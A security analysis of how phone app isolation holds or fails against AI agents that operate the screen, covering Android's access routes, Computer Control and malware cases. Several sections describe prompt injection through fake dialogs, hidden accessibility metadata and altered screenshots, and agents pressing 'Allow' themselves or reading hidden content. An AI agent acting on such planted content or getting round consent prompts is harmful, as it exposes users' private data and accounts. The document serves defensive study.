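# Which app-isolation guarantees fail against an AI agent that reads the screen and injects input

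## What app isolation promises, and what a screen-operating agent changes

App isolation is the set of operating-system rules that stop one app from reading another app's data or acting inside it without permission. Android phones and iPhones both have such rules, so a person can install a free game next to a banking app and reasonably expect that the game can't read their balance. The rules assume that only a person reads the screen, and that a program must therefore request another app's data from the operating system. That assumption was mostly safe for years, but AI agents now read the screen and tap on it too.

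On traditional desktop systems, a program runs with the authority of whoever started it. A word processor can open any file its user can open, and so can ransomware that the user opened by mistake. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Android Platform Security Model* that such ransomware doesn't violate the desktop's security model, since it only rewrites files that the user's account may rewrite. Their paper describes the model that Google's engineers had been building into Android for a decade. Under one of its five rules, apps are "not considered to be fully authorized agents for user actions". Android instead treats each app as a separate and possibly hostile party. It also lets people install apps from anywhere, with no central vetting, so isolation has to work against code that nobody has checked.

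According to Android's *Application Sandbox* documentation, Android isolates apps with the existing Linux mechanism for keeping human users of the same machine out of each other's files. It gives every app its own user ID and process. If app A tries to open app B's data, the kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks it, and getting around this generally means compromising the kernel itself. iPhones achieve similar isolation. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app has its own home directory, and a third-party app that needs information from outside it must use services the system provides.

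Apps still need to exchange data, and on Android everyone involved must agree to the transfer. Mayrhofer and colleagues use sharing as their example. The user picks the receiving app in a share dialog. The sending app's developer has built in a way to start the share, and the receiving app's developer has chosen to accept it. The platform then gives the receiving app that one item and prevents it from using the same link to fetch anything else. The user, either developer or the platform can block the transfer. Developers may also set up exchanges between their own apps, but no app can simply take another app's data.

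A user can move information between apps by reading it in one and typing it into another. This doesn't require either developer's agreement or a decision by the platform. Nobody would want to prevent it, since a phone would be nearly useless if people couldn't copy a number by hand.

### An agent on the user's route

A screen-operating agent is an AI system that reads other apps through screenshots or the accessibility tree and operates them by injecting input. The accessibility tree is the structured description of on-screen elements (labels, text, buttons) that an app exposes to assistive software such as screen readers. Injecting input means sending taps, clicks or keystrokes from software so that apps receive them as if a person had made them.

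Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, analyzed nine phone agents and found two ways of reading the screen, from images and from the interface's underlying structure. Some agents use both. An agent that uses images runs text recognition and icon detection on a screenshot, or gives the whole screenshot to a model that can interpret it. An agent that uses structure can find, for example, the name field on a WeChat contact card by the field's internal identifier. With either method, the agent repeatedly reads the screen, picks one action and carries it out.

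One example covers all the guarantees. A user asks an agent to find a booking code in a chat app and enter it in an airline app. The phone also has a bank app and a game from a developer the user doesn't know. The agent opens the chat app, scrolls until it finds the code, switches to the airline app, taps the booking field and types the code.

The chat app opened its own message file under its own user ID, as it is allowed to, and drew the messages on the screen. The agent captured the screen and never tried to open the message file, so the kernel had no request to refuse. The airline app then received the code as typed input and looked up the booking with its own authority. The code moved from one app to the other without either developer agreeing to the transfer.

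The operating system enforces app isolation on the requests that programs make, but its design reserved the screen and touch input for the person. When an app asks for the phone's location, for instance, the location service checks whether the calling app's user ID holds the location permission, and can refuse the request if it doesn't. A picture on the display has no caller whose permission the system could check. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about apps, which take commands through buttons and menus meant for people and have no dedicated channel for commands from an agent.

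Software can't capture other apps or inject taps until someone grants it that power, either through an accessibility service (an Android component built for assistive technology) or through Computer Control, a framework for preinstalled assistants that, according to Android, requires no changes in the apps they operate. But that grant is broad, and once an agent has it, many of the narrower checks between apps no longer apply to what it does.

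Android's designers anticipated this threat in outline, since the threat model in Mayrhofer and colleagues lists both reading content from another app's interface and injecting input into it. The problem predates language models. In *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility*, Kalysch, Bove and Müller tested the 1,100 most downloaded apps on Google Play against attacks that used the accessibility interface, and found 99.25% of them vulnerable. Google marked three of the seven bugs they reported between December 2017 and March 2018 as "won't fix". Newer models make automation more general, because an agent can work out an unfamiliar app from what it shows, whereas an older script needed separate programming for each scenario.

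### A test for each guarantee

"App isolation" covers a lot of separate promises, and an agent doesn't affect them all in the same way. Four questions sort them out:

1. What does the guarantee protect?
2. Against whom does it protect it?
3. Where does the check happen?
4. Does the protected thing ever pass through the display or the input?

The last question matters most, because if the answer is no, an agent confined to the screen can't reach the thing. The question about the adversary is easy to skip, and skipping it produces false alarms. For example, a lock screen protects the phone against a thief, so an agent that works for the owner after the owner has unlocked the phone hasn't defeated the lock screen.

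Each guarantee then gets one of three verdicts.

A guarantee **holds** if the system still prevents the outcome it was meant to prevent. Android can keep an app's cryptographic keys in a hardware-isolated environment, where even an attacker who controls the kernel can't read them. The app uses such a key without displaying it, so an agent can't read it from a screenshot. But keeping a key secret doesn't control what people or programs get it to sign. Android 9 introduced Protected Confirmation for that purpose. It lets an app require the user to see a message on the screen and then press a physical button, which an injected tap can't do, before a key is used.

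A guarantee **holds in form only** when nobody breaks the check but the outcome it was meant to prevent happens anyway. In the booking example, private storage held in form only, because no other app could open the chat app's files, yet the agent still got the code.

A guarantee **fails** if the agent itself satisfies or defeats the check. In the share dialog, for example, the user consents by selecting the receiving app. If an agent with access to the dialog injects that tap, it satisfies the check, and the system goes ahead with the transfer.

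These verdicts are only about the mechanism, and a guarantee can fail without anything bad happening. In the booking example, the user wanted the code moved, and an agent that couldn't move it would be no use to them.

### Three situations that look alike to the phone

Discussions of agent security often conflate three cases. The operating system may handle the same screen captures and taps in all three, but the cases differ in who wants the result.

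**A faithful agent can see more than it needs.** Private data can leak even when nobody attacks the phone. The agent needs only one booking code, but on the way to it the chat app shows the names of other contacts and the first lines of their messages, and a notification from the bank app may appear at the top. *PriMobiBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of leak, attributes the problem to the way agents keep taking screenshots for as long as the task runs. Those screenshots aren't limited to what the task requires. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, each image then goes to a model service for interpretation, so a contact's message can leave the phone without the contact or the chat app's developer having any say. The user agreed to the task but probably didn't think about the rest of the screen.

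**An agent misled by what it reads.** The user and the agent's maker are both honest, but some of the text on the screen comes from an attacker. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests this case. The attacker can't change the user's request or the agent's instructions, and can only plant content in ordinary apps where the agent will come across it. In the example, the attacker could be a stranger who sends a chat message, or it could be the game, which can't open the bank app's files or tap outside its own window. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), an app needs no special permissions to post notifications or to draw fake system dialogs inside its own window. If the agent believes such a dialog, the game can act outside its own window through the agent.

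Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more authority than its requester, who leads it to use that authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory. A user told it to send debugging output to a file name that belonged to the billing file in that directory. Every permission check passed, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

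The confused deputy problem is harder to fix in an agent than in a compiler. Hardy's remedy was to have the compiler state which authority it was using for each file, a rule that can be written into the compiler's code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent receives the hostile request inside a document or an email, mixed in with everything else it reads, and that its decision about what to do with the request is probabilistic. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) extends the idea to an agent that obeys no hostile request but misperceives the interface and so carries out a privileged action it never intended.

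Malware with the same capabilities as a screen-operating agent can read the screen and tap directly, so the attacker doesn't need to fool an agent. *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026) describes a recent example from Taiwan's police. A fake video app shows a false "Google Play update" screen, installs a second program with no icon, and then keeps showing tutorials that ask the user to switch on the Accessibility permission. Once the user does, the criminals can operate the phone remotely, capture passwords as the owner enters them, and read or delete incoming texts, including one-time codes from banks. By 21 November the police had received more than 100 reports of money leaving online bank accounts without the owners' knowledge, with losses of over NT$17.42 million, and had found the trojan on some victims' phones.

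This kind of attack is well established. *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control of Android* (Coker, 2026) reports another trojan that abuses the same accessibility service to take over phones and collect banking credentials. The technical distinction between malware and agents has also started to blur, as RatHat uses AI to find its way around the phones it infects (Arntz, 2026, *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*).

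The distinction affects which remedies work. *Not an A11y* (2026) draws it for accessibility, distinguishing a benign agent that takes in attacker-influenced content from the malicious services that earlier research focused on. Keeping the accessibility permission away from unknown apps would have stopped the Taiwanese trojan, but it would not protect a user whose trusted agent acts on a fake dialog in a game, because the game never needed the permission. Even with no attacker involved, the faithful agent will keep taking screenshots of other people's messages unless something limits what it can see.

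## How an agent gets the screen and the input on a phone

How much an agent can see depends largely on how it gets the screen. Android has five routes to the screen or input: accessibility services, screen capture with the user's consent, the Android Debug Bridge (ADB, a developer tool for controlling a phone from a computer), the system permission INJECT_EVENTS, and Computer Control. Google designed only Computer Control for AI agents. The others exist for disabled users, screen sharing, software developers and phone manufacturers, but agents use them too.

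### Accessibility services

Any developer can put an accessibility service in an ordinary app, but only the user can start it, by turning it on in the phone's settings. According to Google's *AccessibilityService* reference, the service then runs in the background, and the system notifies it when the interface changes, for example when the user presses a button. If its developer has declared that it retrieves window content, it can read the accessibility tree of the windows on the screen. Since Android 11 it can also take screenshots, although Android 14 and later return an error if it tries to capture a window with secure content. A single service can therefore supply both agents that read images and agents that read the accessibility tree.

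An accessibility service can pick an element from the tree, such as a button or text field, and perform an action on it, or it can send a gesture to chosen coordinates on the touch screen. It can also press Back and Home, open the notifications and lock the phone. According to Google's *Create your own accessibility service (Views)*, services have been able to act on behalf of users since 2011, and to scroll and interact with text fields since 2012. This control is deliberately broad because someone who can't use a touch screen needs software that can press whatever they would have pressed.

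A developer can list the apps an accessibility service handles, and without a list the service covers every app. The list provides little security because the developer writes it and can change it from the service's own code, and because it only filters which apps' events reach the service. In the booking example, the user can't turn the service on for only the chat and airline apps, so turning it on also gives the agent access to the bank app. Company administrators can specify which apps may use accessibility features, as MITRE's *Input Injection* describes, but this doesn't confine an approved agent to particular apps.

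Google has been closing this route to agents, first through its store. *Use of the AccessibilityService API* bans any use that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". It still allows automation that follows a fixed, human-written script. Verified accessibility tools are exempt, but a general assistant doesn't qualify as one, even if its voice control helps some people with motor impairments. Google announced the wording in October 2025, effective 28 January 2026, and presented it as a clarification of existing rules. One reason it gave was that autonomous apps can circumvent Android's privacy controls.

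A store policy doesn't change what the phone allows, though. *Omni*, an experimental open-source agent, taps, types and swipes through the accessibility interface. Its community build needs neither Google Play nor a Google sign-in, so the store's ban doesn't apply to it.

### Advanced Protection in Android 17

Android 17 moved part of the restriction into the operating system through Advanced Protection, an optional mode that turns on Android's strictest defenses with one switch. Google announced in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) that on Android 17 the mode would remove accessibility access from every app without the accessibility-tool label.

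Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes a pre-release test of the change, in which a Pixel 9a with Advanced Protection on refused to give accessibility access to dynamicSpot, an app that displays floating pop-ups. In this mode, Android also revokes access that such apps already have. A second phone, running stable Android 16, still allowed dynamicSpot with Advanced Protection on.

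The restriction remained in the final release of Android 17, which Google began shipping to Pixel phones on 16 June 2026. The launch post, *Check out what's new in Android 17* (Chau, 2026), mentions only an "enhanced" Advanced Protection mode, but Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17* lists the accessibility change among the features of the rollout. The security company Bitdefender also confirms the change. Its Android app used accessibility access for web protection, chat protection and detecting unusual app behavior, but on Android 17 that setting is greyed out while Advanced Protection is on.

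This stops a general-purpose agent from using the accessibility route, but only on phones whose owners have switched the mode on. The restriction also depends on the label, which developers set in their own app's files. Google Play reviews apps that use the label, but apps from outside the store don't get that review.

### Screen capture with consent

Android also lets an ordinary app record the display, as video-call and casting apps do. Recording provides only pixels, so an agent that uses it still needs another way to tap.

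Consent for screen capture is stricter than for accessibility services. According to Google's *Media projection*, an app must get the user's approval before each capture session, and since Android 14 the system rejects attempts to reuse an old approval. On Android 15 QPR1 and later, a prominent chip in the status bar shows that capture is under way, and the user can tap it to stop. Locking the screen also ends the session.

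Since Android 14, the user can usually share one app's window instead of the whole display. The capture then leaves out notifications and the status bar, so an agent reading the chat app wouldn't see a notification from the bank. It also leaves out other apps, so the agent would need a second session to see the airline app. An agent that works across apps therefore has a practical reason to request the whole display, and the app making the request can remove the single-window option.

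One approval to share the screen covers every screenshot until someone stops the session. If a user approves sharing for a booking, the agent can keep taking screenshots after it has found the code.

### The debugging bridge

Most open-source agents don't run on the phone. Zhang and colleagues use "third-party agents" to mean software that controls the phone from a computer and comes from someone other than the phone's manufacturer. All five agents they tested work over Android Debug Bridge (ADB). The computer requests a screenshot, and the phone sends back the image, in some cases with a description of the layout. After the model chooses an action, the computer turns it into a command: coordinates for a tap, characters for text, or a key event for Back or Home.

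Before an agent from the Chinese AI company Z.ai can control a phone, the user has to set the phone up. According to the agent's documentation, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, the user taps the phone's build number ten times to unlock developer mode and turns on USB debugging. They then install an app called ADB Keyboard and enable it as an input method so that the agent can type. They also authorize the connection in a popup on the phone. If the agent can open apps but can't tap, the user may have to turn on a second developer setting, according to the project's setup guide, *README coding agent*.

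In these steps, the user approves a computer without selecting any apps, and that computer can then capture and operate whatever the phone displays. Z.ai lists more than 50 apps that its agent supports, including WhatsApp, Gmail and Amazon, but Android doesn't restrict the agent to that list. The agent can also ask the user to take over at a login page or captcha, but only if the model recognizes the situation and chooses that action.

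Using a debugging tool as a permanent control channel can expose the user's computer to attack as well as the phone. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of these agents save each screenshot to the phone's shared storage before sending it to the computer. A malicious app with storage permission can alter the image there, so the agent bases its decision on a false screen. The researchers combined attacks of this kind to run arbitrary commands on the connected computer from an app whose only permission was access to external storage.

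### INJECT_EVENTS and manufacturer-signed software

Android's INJECT_EVENTS permission lets an app send input to other apps, but users can't grant it. Bayton's catalog of Android system apps lists it as a signature-level permission for platform-signed apps, which means Android gives it only to software signed with the same key as the operating system. The phone's manufacturer controls that key, so an outside developer has to persuade the manufacturer to sign its software. The phone's owner sees no Android prompt about the permission.

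Jimmy's code change *Add INJECT_KEY_EVENTS permission* introduced a newer, related permission that lets privileged software create a virtual keyboard whose key presses can go to any window on any display. According to a comment in the code, the permission is not for third-party apps.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, works with phone manufacturers to offer its Doubao phone assistant. Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025) reports that the assistant first appeared on ZTE's Nubia M153, a phone on limited sale, and that ByteDance wanted partnerships with more manufacturers because the assistant can't work without their authorization. Industry technicians quoted in Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* pointed out that the assistant holds the INJECT_EVENTS permission, and one described the assistant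 as effectively part of the operating system.

The technicians said the INJECT_EVENTS permission lets the assistant read the screen as well as simulate taps. Its name suggests input alone, so the assistant probably gets its screenshots through a separate system privilege. The distinction hardly matters in practice, since a manufacturer that grants one can grant the other. ByteDance said users must authorize the assistant before it uses the permission. But the assistant provides that consent step, and the permission itself has no dialog, list of apps or time limit, so those protections exist only if the manufacturer or ByteDance builds them. Several app makers blocked the assistant without waiting to learn whether they had.

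### Computer Control, step by step

With Computer Control, the manufacturer still decides which assistants get access, and those assistants face additional limits. The assistant must come preinstalled and hold a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. utzcoz, who published a detailed reading of Android's source code in March 2026, found that the permission also requires a signing certificate the system already recognizes. An agent like Omni therefore can't use Computer Control, even if its user wants it to.

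The assistant then requests a session and names up to six target apps, which it will operate one after another. According to Android, the system allows one active session at a time, though the code that utzcoz read allowed five. The official figure is the better guide to current behavior, since the public code may include capacity that Google hasn't turned on.

Next, Android shows a dialog asking the user whether to allow the session. Because Android controls the dialog, the assistant can't reword it or leave it out. utzcoz found three buttons, which allow the session once, refuse it, or always allow it. The dialog also filters touches to stop another app from using an overlay to trick the user into pressing a button.

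Choosing "always" in the dialog may let the assistant automate more apps than it requested. Android describes the dialog as permission to automate the requested target apps, but in the source code, "always" sets a single switch for the assistant, and later sessions start without a dialog. If shipped phones work the same way, a user who chose "always" while ordering coffee has also approved later sessions in which the assistant picks different apps.

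Once the user agrees, the system checks that the phone is unlocked and creates a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software. The target apps run there in the background while the user does something else on the real screen. They run with their existing local data, so the chat app opens with the user's real messages and the airline app with the user's account. The virtual display separates the agent from other apps on the phone, but not from the data in the target apps.

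A setting determines how strictly the agent is confined to its target apps. utzcoz describes a strict policy, which lets only the target apps open on the virtual display, and an older one, which lets any app open except the component that shows permission dialogs. The strict policy keeps the bank app in the booking example out of the agent's reach, which neither an accessibility service nor an ADB connection can guarantee. With the older policy, the list of six apps would do little to confine the agent.

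The assistant works from screenshots of the virtual display and sends input through a virtual touch screen, keyboard and direction pad. According to utzcoz, a tap is an immediate press and release, a swipe moves through eleven intermediate points over about half a second, and a newer method inserts text directly into the active field without opening the on-screen keyboard. The system then waits for the app to settle, typically two seconds after a tap and three after opening an app, before it signals to the assistant that the screen is stable. These waits make the agent slower than a practiced user.

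In the last step, the assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can also take over without being prompted. A live view mirrors the virtual display and can forward the user's touches to it, or the system can move the apps to the phone's real screen. If the assistant's process dies, the session closes automatically.

Google's Gemini assistant is the main product built on this approach. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the feature is in beta on the Pixel 10, 10 Pro and 10 Pro XL and on the Galaxy S26 series. It works in English for adults in the United States and Korea (in Korea, only on Samsung phones), and in selected apps for tasks such as ordering food and booking rides. Users can always allow it, be asked every time, or not allow it. In an Android 16 beta, the default was to ask every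 time, and 9to5Google found that only the Google app was eligible for the permission. Other manufacturers and assistants may have to wait, because Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still calls Computer Control an "upcoming" interface.

Google is tightening some limits and may loosen others. In March, utzcoz found no way for a company to control the feature on employees' phones. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* now says that the system blocks agents inside work profiles, the separate areas that hold an employer's apps, and that administrators can turn off automation elsewhere on company-owned phones. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported in July that unreleased code would let a trusted app see and operate the apps the user has allowed even while the phone is locked. The user would first pair the app with a PIN. Google may never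 release the feature, but if it does, a session would no longer mean that the owner had recently unlocked the phone.

### iPhones

iPhone apps can reach beyond their own storage only through Apple's services, so an agent on an iPhone needs some form of access that Apple provides. The open-source Open-AutoGLM gets it through Apple's developer tools. RepoPilot's *Open AutoGLM* describes an iPhone version that connects through WebDriverAgent and XCUITest, which developers use to automate tests of app interfaces. Much as with ADB, a program on a computer operates a phone that its owner has set up for development.

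It is weaker evidence about ordinary iPhone apps. The use of testing tools doesn't prove that Apple offers App Store developers no way to capture other apps' screens, and it doesn't settle what Apple's own assistant can do with Apple's privileges. For Android the comparison is firmer:

| Route | Who may use it | What the user approves | What it reads | What it injects | Limited to named apps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
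| Accessibility service | Any developer, though Google Play bans autonomous use and Android 17's Advanced Protection blocks unlabeled apps | The service, in settings | Accessibility tree and screenshots | Actions on elements, gestures, text, Back and Home | No, unless the service limits itself |
| Screen capture | Any app | Each capture session | Pixels of the display or one window | Nothing | Only if the user shares one window |
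| ADB | Software on an authorized computer | Developer mode, USB debugging and the computer | Screenshots, sometimes the layout | Taps, swipes, text and keys | No |
| INJECT_EVENTS | Software with the operating system's signature | Nothing in Android itself; Doubao adds its own consent | Probably nothing without another privilege | Taps and other input | No |
| Computer Control | Preinstalled assistants with a known signing certificate | Each session, or all sessions with "always allow" | Screenshots of the virtual display | Taps, swipes, text and Back | Up to six per session, if the strict policy is on |

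## Private storage for each app

Permission to capture the screen or inject taps doesn't let an agent open another app's private files. Android and iOS both enforce this restriction in the operating system, and Android has tightened it several times. But an agent can still read much of the same data on the screen, because the apps that own the files display their contents.

### How each platform separates files

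Android originally relied on Linux user IDs alone to keep apps out of each other's files. But Linux ordinarily lets a file's owner decide who else can read it, so a careless developer could make an app's data readable to every app on the phone. According to Android, this practice led to leaks, and malware aimed at email clients and similar apps often exploited it.

Android's second layer is SELinux, a Linux security system with central rules that apply to every program, whatever a file's owner prefers. According to the Android Open Source Project, the app sandbox has used it since Android 4.3. At first it did little to separate downloaded apps from each other, since in Android 5.0 they all still ran in the same SELinux context. Android 9 gave each app built for that version or later its own SELinux sandbox, which prevents developers from making the app's data readable to everyone.

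Phones also have shared storage for photos, downloads and other files that several apps need. Apps could browse folders there directly, including the camera folder, until Android 10 restricted this. An app now gets photos, videos and audio through a system index called MediaStore, and it has to ask for other files, such as PDFs, through a system request to open a document. Shared storage is still much less private than an app's own directory. This is a problem because some of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested save their screenshots there.

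iPhones don't use a separate user ID for each app. All third-party apps run as the same low-privilege user, "mobile", and the sandbox keeps them apart. According to Apple's *File System Basics*, the installer creates several containers for a new app, including one for the app itself and one for its data and the user's. The app can work with files only inside its own sandbox directory, although it may request extra containers, such as one for iCloud. Any special rights come from entitlements, which are digitally signed into the app so that nobody can change them later.

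Macs have a similar system, the App Sandbox. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists it as a requirement for distribution through the App Store, but developers who distribute their apps in other ways can leave it out. When a sandboxed app first runs, macOS creates a container for its files in the user's Library folder. For years the sandbox protected the rest of the Mac from the app, but nothing stopped an unsandboxed program from accessing the app's container, as the security company SentinelOne noted when Apple announced a fix.

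Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* says that since macOS 14, the system has used an app's code signature to link it to its container, and asks the user before any other app can access that container. If the user agrees, that other app can read every sandboxed app's container until it exits. In macOS 15, Apple extended the protection to group containers, which several apps from one developer can share. Apple's *Protecting local app data using containers on macOS* recommends group containers to developers whose apps don't use the App Sandbox. An unsandboxed app that keeps its data elsewhere still depends on the weaker file rules of an ordinary desktop.

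The Mac's check therefore ends in a dialog, whereas the phones block access. If an agent's click can answer that dialog, the guarantee fails. Apple appears to have anticipated this kind of problem, since *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that accessibility and automation need the user's permission so that they don't circumvent other protections.

### Data the app displays

In the booking example, the chat app opened its own message file and displayed the messages, and the agent captured them from the screen without requesting the file. Stronger encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the app has to decrypt a message before anyone can read it.

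Criminals already use this method. ThreatFabric's *Sturnus* (2025) describes an Android banking trojan that waits for the victim to open WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram. It then reads contacts, whole conversations and new messages from the accessibility tree, without breaking the apps' end-to-end encryption or opening their files. When ThreatFabric published its analysis in November, the malware was fully functional, but its operators still seemed to be testing it. An honest agent with accessibility access can read the same conversations this way.

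The weakness is much older than Sturnus. Kalysch and colleagues argued in 2018 that accessibility services undermine Android's sandbox because they have nearly the same access to the interface as the user. Of the 1,100 apps they studied, 803 had login screens. The researchers typed fake credentials into each one while running three attacks: reading accessibility events, recording the screen, and substituting a malicious keyboard. At least one attack worked on 99.25% of the logins, and all three worked on 90.21%. Finance apps did better than most, but reading accessibility events still worked on 84.9% of them.

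Those tests covered Android 6.0 to 8.1, so the success rates are weak evidence about a current phone. The broader argument is less dated because it doesn't depend on a bug that Google could fix. A screen reader has to read other apps' screens, or a blind person couldn't use those apps.

Even an app without accessibility access can sometimes obtain what another app displays. Wang's *Pixnapping* describes an attack that does this through Android's own programming interfaces and a hardware side channel (a physical effect of computation that software can measure). One version of the attack stole two-factor codes from Google Authenticator in under 30 seconds. Displaying data is therefore a risk even without an agent installed, though an agent can read the screen without such an attack.

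An agent can read any data an app displays, even though private storage still blocks it from opening the app's files directly. It can also reach data that wasn't on the screen when it started, by scrolling back through old messages, opening last year's bank statements or searching for an address, as long as the app would show these to its logged-in user. If the app first requires a fingerprint, the agent has to wait for the user to provide it.

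### Data in the tree but not on the screen

An agent that reads the accessibility tree may get content the user can't see. In *Too Much Accessibility is Harmful!* (2022), Mehralian, Salehnamadi and colleagues looked for such content on 100 screens from 20 Android apps. They found elements that were off the screen, had no area, or were covered by something else. They then built a tool to detect these cases and ran it on 30 apps. In 18 of those apps, the tree included at least one covered element.

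Part of the cause is Android itself, which decides whether an element is visible by comparing its position with that of the elements containing it. Android doesn't check whether a neighboring element covers the element, so text behind a full-screen panel can still count as visible.

This matters most when the panel is a lock. App lockers put a PIN screen in front of other apps, and Mehralian and colleagues found that TalkBack, Android's standard screen reader, could get past several of them, including one with more than 100 million installations. In a locker called AppLock, a TalkBack user could reach the list of protected apps and switch off their locks without entering the PIN. TalkBack also read out an entire subscriber-only article in a meditation app. The researchers also cite reports from iPhone users that VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, had bypassed the passcode in several versions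 of iOS and reached contacts, photos and notes.

The Android tests ran on Android 11, and the developers may since have fixed their apps. But attackers could still use hidden elements in 2025. According to ThreatFabric, Sturnus can use the tree to operate elements that are off the screen or in windows that block screenshots with FLAG_SECURE.

The accessibility tree describes only parts of the interface that the app has already created, so it normally won't contain a message from three years ago until the agent scrolls near it. *PriMobiBench* also found that most agents rely mainly on screenshots. Private storage protects covered text from an agent that has only screenshots, but an agent that reads the tree can get that text without access to the app's files.

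Hidden text can also endanger the agent. One attack in *Not an A11y* puts instructions in accessibility metadata, where the agent reads them with the rest of the accessibility tree but a user watching the screen can't see them.

### Data the app never displays

Apps store some data that they have no reason to display. For example, a messaging app keeps a session token, which proves to the server that this copy of the app has already logged in. Someone who copies the token may be able to use the account from another machine without the password. The Mac malware XCSSET stole Telegram tokens for this purpose. *CVE-2023-42929*, by jhftss, describes how the malware copied them from Telegram's group container, at a time when macOS protected the containers of only a few of Apple's own apps.

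An agent confined to the screen doesn't get the session token in the app's private storage, however long it uses the app. If the user stops trusting the agent, turning off its access stops it from seeing new messages, whereas a thief with a valid token can keep reading them until the service ends the session.

Cryptographic keys can have even stronger protection, since some phones keep them in isolated hardware. Threema's *Local Data Security with Android Keystore* explains that the company's messaging app can't read or export its own key. The app passes data to Android's Keystore, which encrypts or decrypts it and returns the result. A thief who copied the encrypted files to another device would therefore lack the key, but an agent could read the messages on the phone's screen after the app had decrypted them.

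An agent that can only read the screen and inject input can't get data from an app's private storage unless the app displays it. But the developer decides what the app can display. A cryptocurrency wallet might encrypt its stored signing key but also have a menu that shows the recovery phrase, from which anyone can reconstruct the key. An agent that can open that menu can get the key without reading the stored file.

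An agent may also get lasting access without seeing any secret. Some messaging services let a logged-in user link another device to the account. If an agent links an attacker's device, the service creates a new session with its own token, while the old token stays in private storage. Developers can make this harder by requiring a fingerprint or some other check that the agent can't perform.

### Changing another app's data

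Private storage is also supposed to stop one app from altering another's data, which Apple lists among the purposes of its sandbox. An agent gets around this by pressing the other app's buttons. It can delete a conversation, edit a contact, change a delivery address or export a file. The sandbox allows this because the app is updating its own storage.

Private storage still prevents the agent from making changes that the app doesn't offer. If a chat app has no way to edit a received message, for example, the agent can't rewrite one, although a program that could open the database might. For changes that the app does offer, the guarantee holds only in form, since the agent can make them without opening the files. Some of these changes can do more damage than tampering with a file. Deleting the local database may leave the server's copy intact, while the app's Delete button may remove the conversation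 from all the user's devices.

Graying out a button doesn't always prevent an agent from using it. The Airbnb app that Mehralian and colleagues tested disabled the button for reducing the number of travelers when only one was left. Touching the button did nothing, but an accessibility click still worked, and the researchers managed to request a room for a negative number of people. An agent that injects ordinary taps would have failed too. To stop agents with accessibility access, a developer needs to enforce the rule in the code that processes the request, preferably on the server.

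### How long it takes to read everything

Reading messages through the screen takes longer than opening the message file and copying it, which a program could do almost instantly. Suppose a conversation contains 1,000 messages and the chat app shows ten at a time, so the agent needs about 100 swipes to read them all. In the Computer Control source code from March 2026, utzcoz found a 2.5-second wait after each swipe, which adds up to a little over four minutes. Each swipe also takes about 0.55 seconds, which adds nearly another minute if the wait begins when the swipe ends.

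That delay is not a reliable security measure. It exists to help the assistant avoid looking at a screen that is still changing, and the code marks it as temporary. It is also part of Computer Control, so an agent that uses ADB or an accessibility service doesn't have to wait for it.

Slow scrolling gives large archives some protection. At 2.5 seconds per swipe, reading 50,000 messages would take about three and a half hours, during which the user might check the live view or the messaging service might detect an unusual number of requests for old messages. A four-minute read is much less likely to be noticed, particularly when the app runs on a virtual display and the user is busy with something else.

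A bank balance or a one-time code fits on a single screen, so the delay hardly protects it. The agent can also search a long conversation for "passport" or "password" and skip the rest. If the chat app can export conversations, the agent may need only a few taps to save the whole history as a file.

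## Runtime permission prompts

Private storage protects files that belong to one app, but many apps have good reasons to use location, contacts, the camera and the microphone. Android guards these with runtime permissions, each of which the user grants to one app through a system dialog while the app is in use. An agent can get around this by pressing "Allow" itself or by operating an app that already has the permission. Google has built a defense against the first method into Computer Control, but it doesn't prevent the second.

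### From the request to the record

Before Android 6.0, people approved an app's permissions when they installed it. According to the Android Open Source Project, apps now have to ask while they run, though only for "dangerous" permissions, which expose private data or give control over the device. Reading the calendar is one of these. Android still grants lower-risk permissions, such as changing the wallpaper, automatically at installation.

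Suppose the airline app needs the phone's location to suggest a nearby airport. Its developer has declared the permission in the app's manifest, a file that lists what the app may request. When the user opens the airport finder, the app checks whether it already has the permission and, if not, asks the system for it. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* recommends that the app first explain why it needs the location, because the system's dialog names the permission but not the reason for the request.

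A separate system component called PermissionController draws that dialog, and the airline app can't customize it. According to the Android Open Source Project's *PermissionController* page, the same component grants and manages permissions, tracks their use, and handles roles, such as which app is the default for text messages. Phone manufacturers can change the dialog's colors and fonts, but not its position or the rules for when it appears. A background service can't request a permission directly, so the request has to come from a part of the app that has a screen.

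The user then presses "Allow" or "Deny". The system records the answer for the airline app and reports it to the app. If the user pressed "Allow", the location service will accept the app's requests until the user withdraws the permission. Since Android 11, the system can also withdraw permissions from apps that nobody has used for a long time.

For a few permissions, pressing "Allow" isn't enough. Access to text messages and call logs is "hard-restricted", which means only apps on an allowlist can get it. The installer, such as Google Play, usually decides which apps are on the list, and users can't add one by hand.

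An ordinary app can't write its own entry in the permission record. But a tap on the permission prompt creates that entry, and an agent that operates the screen can inject taps.

### Software that presses "Allow"

Android malware has used accessibility services to grant itself permissions for years. MITRE lists two trojans that do this. BRATA injects taps to grant permissions, and Cerberus grants itself additional permissions without any user action. Guardsquare, a mobile security company, lists self-granted permissions among the usual effects of malicious accessibility services.

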